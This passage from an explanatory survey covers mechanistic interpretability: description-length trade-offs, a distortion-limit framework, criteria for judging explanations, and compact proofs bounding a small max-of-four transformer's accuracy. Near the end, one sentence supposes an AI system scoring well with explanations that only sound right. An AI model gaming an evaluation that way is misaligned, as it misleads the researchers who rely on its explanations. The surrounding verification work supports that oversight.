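The choice of description language can have a similar effect. A rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated mechanisms that share a direction, and a penalty that only counts active pieces does not favour separating them. The 2026 version therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than how often the network needs a piece, so one piece needed on half the inputs adds more to the penalty than two pieces each needed on a quarter. Bushnaq and colleagues describe rank and frequency as stand-ins, and say the field has no general measure of how simple a computation is.

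The amount and type of data matter too. In the shortcut example, suppose a researcher explained only 2,000 answers from a network trained on 20,000 labels. With similar description lengths, the researcher would describe a simpler network than the one that exists. More answers would help only if they included cases where the shortcut and the rule disagree.

The measure of distortion can also fail to detect a wrong computation. APD mainly compares outputs, and Braun and colleagues warn that its components could reach the right output by different steps from the network's. In some experiments, they therefore also trained the components to match some of the network's internal activations.

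### Setting a limit on distortion

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build these choices into a general framework, published in May. They start from the two-part code but don't add the two parts together. When scientists fit a theory to noisy measurements, they have to trade accuracy against complexity. A network's weights contain no such noise, so the researcher can set a limit ε on distortion and look for the least complex explanation within it:

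minimise complexity, subject to distortion ≤ ε

In the earlier example of a rule with an exception on 3% of inputs, an error limit of 0.03 or more would allow the rule alone, while a limit of 0.01 would require the explanation to include the exception. The researcher no longer has to guess which λ would keep the exception, but still has to decide how much error to accept. Either limit would allow an explanation to leave out an exception that affects one input in a thousand.

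The framework also applies the limit to parts of the explanation as well as the whole. A reader should be able to use a component's description to reproduce what the component does to within ε. This rules out explanations that get the right output by the wrong steps. But the framework lets researchers restructure the network before explaining it, and its approximate version checks only that the network's overall behaviour stays within the limit. If that check uses ordinary inputs, the restructuring could remove a backup. Gauderis and colleagues note that researchers can measure distortion on interventions instead, which could expose the missing backup.

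They divide complexity into the length of the network's decomposition and the difficulty of relating its parts to human concepts. A shorter decomposition improves the explanation only if

reduction in decomposition length ≥ increase in difficulty of interpretation

The second quantity depends on the reader. The researchers prove that a shorter decomposition is always at least as good an explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to networks that people find easier to understand, but they assume such a code and don't provide one. They also report no experiments, so the framework clarifies what a method should optimise but doesn't show that optimising it recovers known mechanisms.

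### Simplicity as one criterion among several

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to ask how researchers should choose between competing explanations. They were partly responding to a case in which two groups studying the same task proposed contradictory mechanisms that both seemed valid.

An explanation's simplicity can be measured by the number of things it mentions, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. In an example with two dictionaries, the wider one uses fewer latents per token (14 instead of 20) but needs more bits (378 instead of 340).

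The other criteria include accuracy on the data used to build the explanation, accuracy on later data, how well the explanation connects separate observations, and whether it appeals to general laws. No matter how simple it is, an explanation of a mechanism must make testable predictions and trace a causal chain.

Another criterion is that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that no small change improves the score

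log(accuracy) − complexity

If complexity is measured in bits and the logarithm is base 2, this is the negative of the two-part code length, so the shortest description always passes. A description must also be accurate on later data, and one that omits a backup may not be.

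## Short proofs about a small transformer's accuracy

Methods based on description length test an explanation on a sample of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked what an explanation lets a researcher prove about every input. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove its accuracy using far less computation than running it on every input would take. The length of the proof measures the explanation's complexity, and the gap between the proven and true accuracy shows how much the explanation's omissions lower the accuracy that can be proven.

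"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no MLPs. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

Each proof consists of a program that reads a model's weights and calculates a number b, and a mathematical argument showing that the model's accuracy is at least b, whatever the weights are. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The time researchers spend studying the model doesn't count. A wrong explanation can make b too low, but it can't raise b above the true accuracy.

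### From brute force to shorter proofs

The simplest proof runs the model on every input. It takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy, but explains nothing. Running the model on half the inputs guarantees an accuracy of at least about 50%, as Gross told Filan in the podcast episode *40* (2025). An explanation is useful only if it gives a better guarantee than this for the same amount of computation.

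Gross and colleagues found that all their models worked in much the same way. The attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so a number four below the largest gets less than 1% as much attention as the largest. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which bypasses the attention head and carries the last number to the output.

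The researchers turned this account into 102 proof strategies, counting brute force, and ran them on all 151 models. The table gives the average results for five of them:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check triples of numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
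| Pairs, with simplified scores and a cheaper error bound | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof relies on the fact that attention outputs a weighted average, so if the model is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that combine them. The third proof avoids checking triples by treating all sufficiently small numbers as if they were the most harmful one. It counts the model as wrong whenever another number is too close to the largest.

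These strategies also work on longer lists. For twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. Checking triples took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Simplifying the attention scores

The fourth proof in the table simplifies the query-key matrix A. Its entry A(q, t) is the score that determines how much attention number t gets when the last number is q. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into its largest component and a remainder:

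A = σ₁uvᵀ + R

In the model that the researchers studied most closely, σ₁ is about 7,440 and the next singular value is about 15. The entries of u are nearly equal, while those of v rise with the size of the number. The first component therefore says that larger numbers get higher scores, whatever the last number is. A simple version of the proof goes as follows:

1. Calculate the first component. The program can do this without working out the whole of A, which is a product of four smaller matrices.
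2. Use it to find how much higher the largest number's score is than another number's. Each step in size adds about 7 to the score, before the model divides all scores by √32.
3. Bound the difference that the remainder could make. Subtracting one entry in a row from another is the same as multiplying R by a vector that contains a 1, a −1 and zeros. That vector has length √2, so

   |R(q, i) − R(q, j)| ≤ √2 × (largest singular value of R)

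4. Assume that the remainder always works against the largest number by this full amount. Count an input as correct only if the model would still give the right answer.

With a second singular value of 15, the bound in step 3 is about 21, which is how much the model's score rises when a number increases by three. The proof therefore can't guarantee that 40 gets more attention than 38, even though the scores rise steadily.

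Gross and colleagues describe this as a pessimal ablation, because it replaces the unexplained part with the most harmful values that the bound allows.

This approach guaranteed an average accuracy of only 28.4% when it used singular values alone. Two refinements raised the guarantee to 67.5% with about the same amount of computation. One bounded the remainder more tightly by comparing entries row by row. The other tightened the bound on sums of two terms that depend on the same number. Bounding each term separately makes the total bound too loose, because the number can take a different worst-case value in each term. Moving the average of one term into the other removes most of this error.

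### Length, tightness and faithfulness

Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds on accuracy. They relied on simplifications that departed further from the model, such as dropping every component of the attention scores except the largest. The clearest evidence is the fall in the bound from 99.9% to 95.3% to 70.2%. The shortest proofs are harder to compare because they use nearly the same number of operations. They differ mainly in how fast the number of operations in one part grows with the size of the model. The total hardly falls because the researchers found no way to check the copying step with far fewer operations.

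The second finding comes from comparing different models under the same strategy, so proof length can't explain the differences in their bounds. The ratio of the first singular value to the second measures how faithfully a single component describes a model's attention scores. Models with a higher ratio had tighter bounds. In the strategy with the clearest trend, an increase of 100 in the ratio was associated with a bound about two percentage points higher, relative to the model's true accuracy. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between models.

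Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding had looser bounds, which seems to contradict the second finding. Gross and colleagues attribute this to Simpson's paradox, where a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. The proofs that use the most understanding are also the shortest, and shortening a proof usually loosens the bound more than the extra understanding tightens it.

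### How small errors add up

The researchers also tried removing the largest components from each of the four matrices that make up A. What was left looked like random noise. When they multiplied the leftovers together, the largest difference between two scores in a row was only 1.85, about a quarter of a step in size. But doing that multiplication is part of what a short proof has to avoid. These are the bounds they got by different methods:

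| How the leftover is bounded | Largest possible difference | Equivalent steps in size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything and look | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Compare rows after multiplying some matrices | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Compare rows without multiplying any matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the matrices' overall sizes (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | 390 |

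The largest singular values of the four matrices are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and their product is about 30. The leftover could be that large only if each matrix's strongest output lined up exactly with the direction the next matrix is most sensitive to. Random matrices rarely line up this way, and the largest singular value of the matrices' product was 7.6. Without knowing why the matrices don't line up, a researcher has to multiply them or allow for the worst case.

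Allowing for the worst case greatly lowers the accuracy a proof can guarantee. For the same models, the fourth proof in the earlier table guarantees 67.5%, while the last, which uses the bound that multiplies no matrices, guarantees only 31.6%. In a deeper network, each layer could amplify the previous layer's worst-case error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small.

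Another option is to estimate the typical error instead of bounding it. When the researchers replaced the leftover entries with random values of similar size, the largest difference averaged 1.31. That is much closer to the true value of 1.85 than any of the bounds, but it is too low, so a proof that relied on it could overstate the model's accuracy. The true value was about four standard deviations above the random average, so the leftover entries weren't purely random.

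In the interview with Filan, Gross described projects to reduce this noise by fine-tuning networks. That wouldn't work for noise from components that are useful on other inputs, because removing it would damage the model.

### Comparison with average-case tests

A circuit can score well on average and still fail badly on particular inputs, as the name-prediction circuit did. A proof must account for every input, so anything the explanation doesn't cover lowers the bound. But a bound on average accuracy can still be high when the model fails on rare inputs. Gross told Filan that the same strategies can be used to give rare inputs more weight, or to try to prove that no failures exist, though the bounds might be much worse.

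Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to examine the case in which two research groups had proposed contradictory mechanisms. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Proofs based on one of the earlier explanations couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Proofs based on their own, more detailed explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. For roughly half the networks, these proofs also guaranteed nothing above 0%, and in many of those cases the researchers found specific ways the network departed from their explanation.

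Interventions had not exposed the gaps in the earlier explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit, the results still supported it. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose bound is only weak evidence against it, because the researcher may have written a poor proof from a good explanation. In an extreme example from Gross and colleagues, bounding the direct path with singular values alone cut the guaranteed accuracy to about 57 inputs out of 16.8 million, even though that path barely affects their models. A better bound on the same path raised the guaranteed accuracy to 63.3%.

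Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because such proofs account for both accuracy and simplicity. Gross also sees them as a target for automated interpretability, since an AI system could not get a good score with an explanation that merely sounds right.

However, the theorem is only about accuracy. Brute force gives the tightest possible bound without identifying any mechanism. The theorem also applies only to the intact model, so a proof can be tight without showing what a backup component would do if the main one failed. And the researcher needs an exact definition of the right answer, which is easy to give for the largest of four numbers but not for most of what language models write.

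### Larger models

Gross and colleagues left out MLPs, which are harder to compress because they are nonlinear. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains an MLP in a small network that adds numbers modulo 59. Its neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. The true error of this approximation was 3–5%, but a proof whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network could guarantee only that the error was at most 48–70%. Rectangles that are too dense in one place partly cancel gaps next to them, and the researchers had no way to account for this with so little computation.

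Researchers have also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, published in June 2026, shows how to build one from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error εₗ at layer l by

εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + new error at layer l

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can amplify a difference in its input. If every K were 2, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors. In the experiments, on a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

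Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so the researchers added a penalty on these interactions. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. With a stronger penalty, the crosscoder's reconstruction of the middle layer was half as good by the same measure. So a penalty that makes an explanation easier to use in a proof can also make it less faithful.

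*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also proves a narrower claim. It certifies that an attention mechanism itself persists, but only for small changes to a given input. Its bounds become looser as models get larger, with a gap of 30 percentage points in layer 1 of GPT-2.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used an automated solver to check small circuits for closing quotation marks and identifying bracket types. The solver could verify that a circuit gives the right outputs and that each of its connections is necessary. At the scale of GPT-2, Somani first had to remove the model's normalisation layers and replace some attention heads with short programs. The rebuilt quotation-mark circuit passed with three connections, but on a closely related bracket task, the circuit matched the model exactly only when it included all 144 heads.
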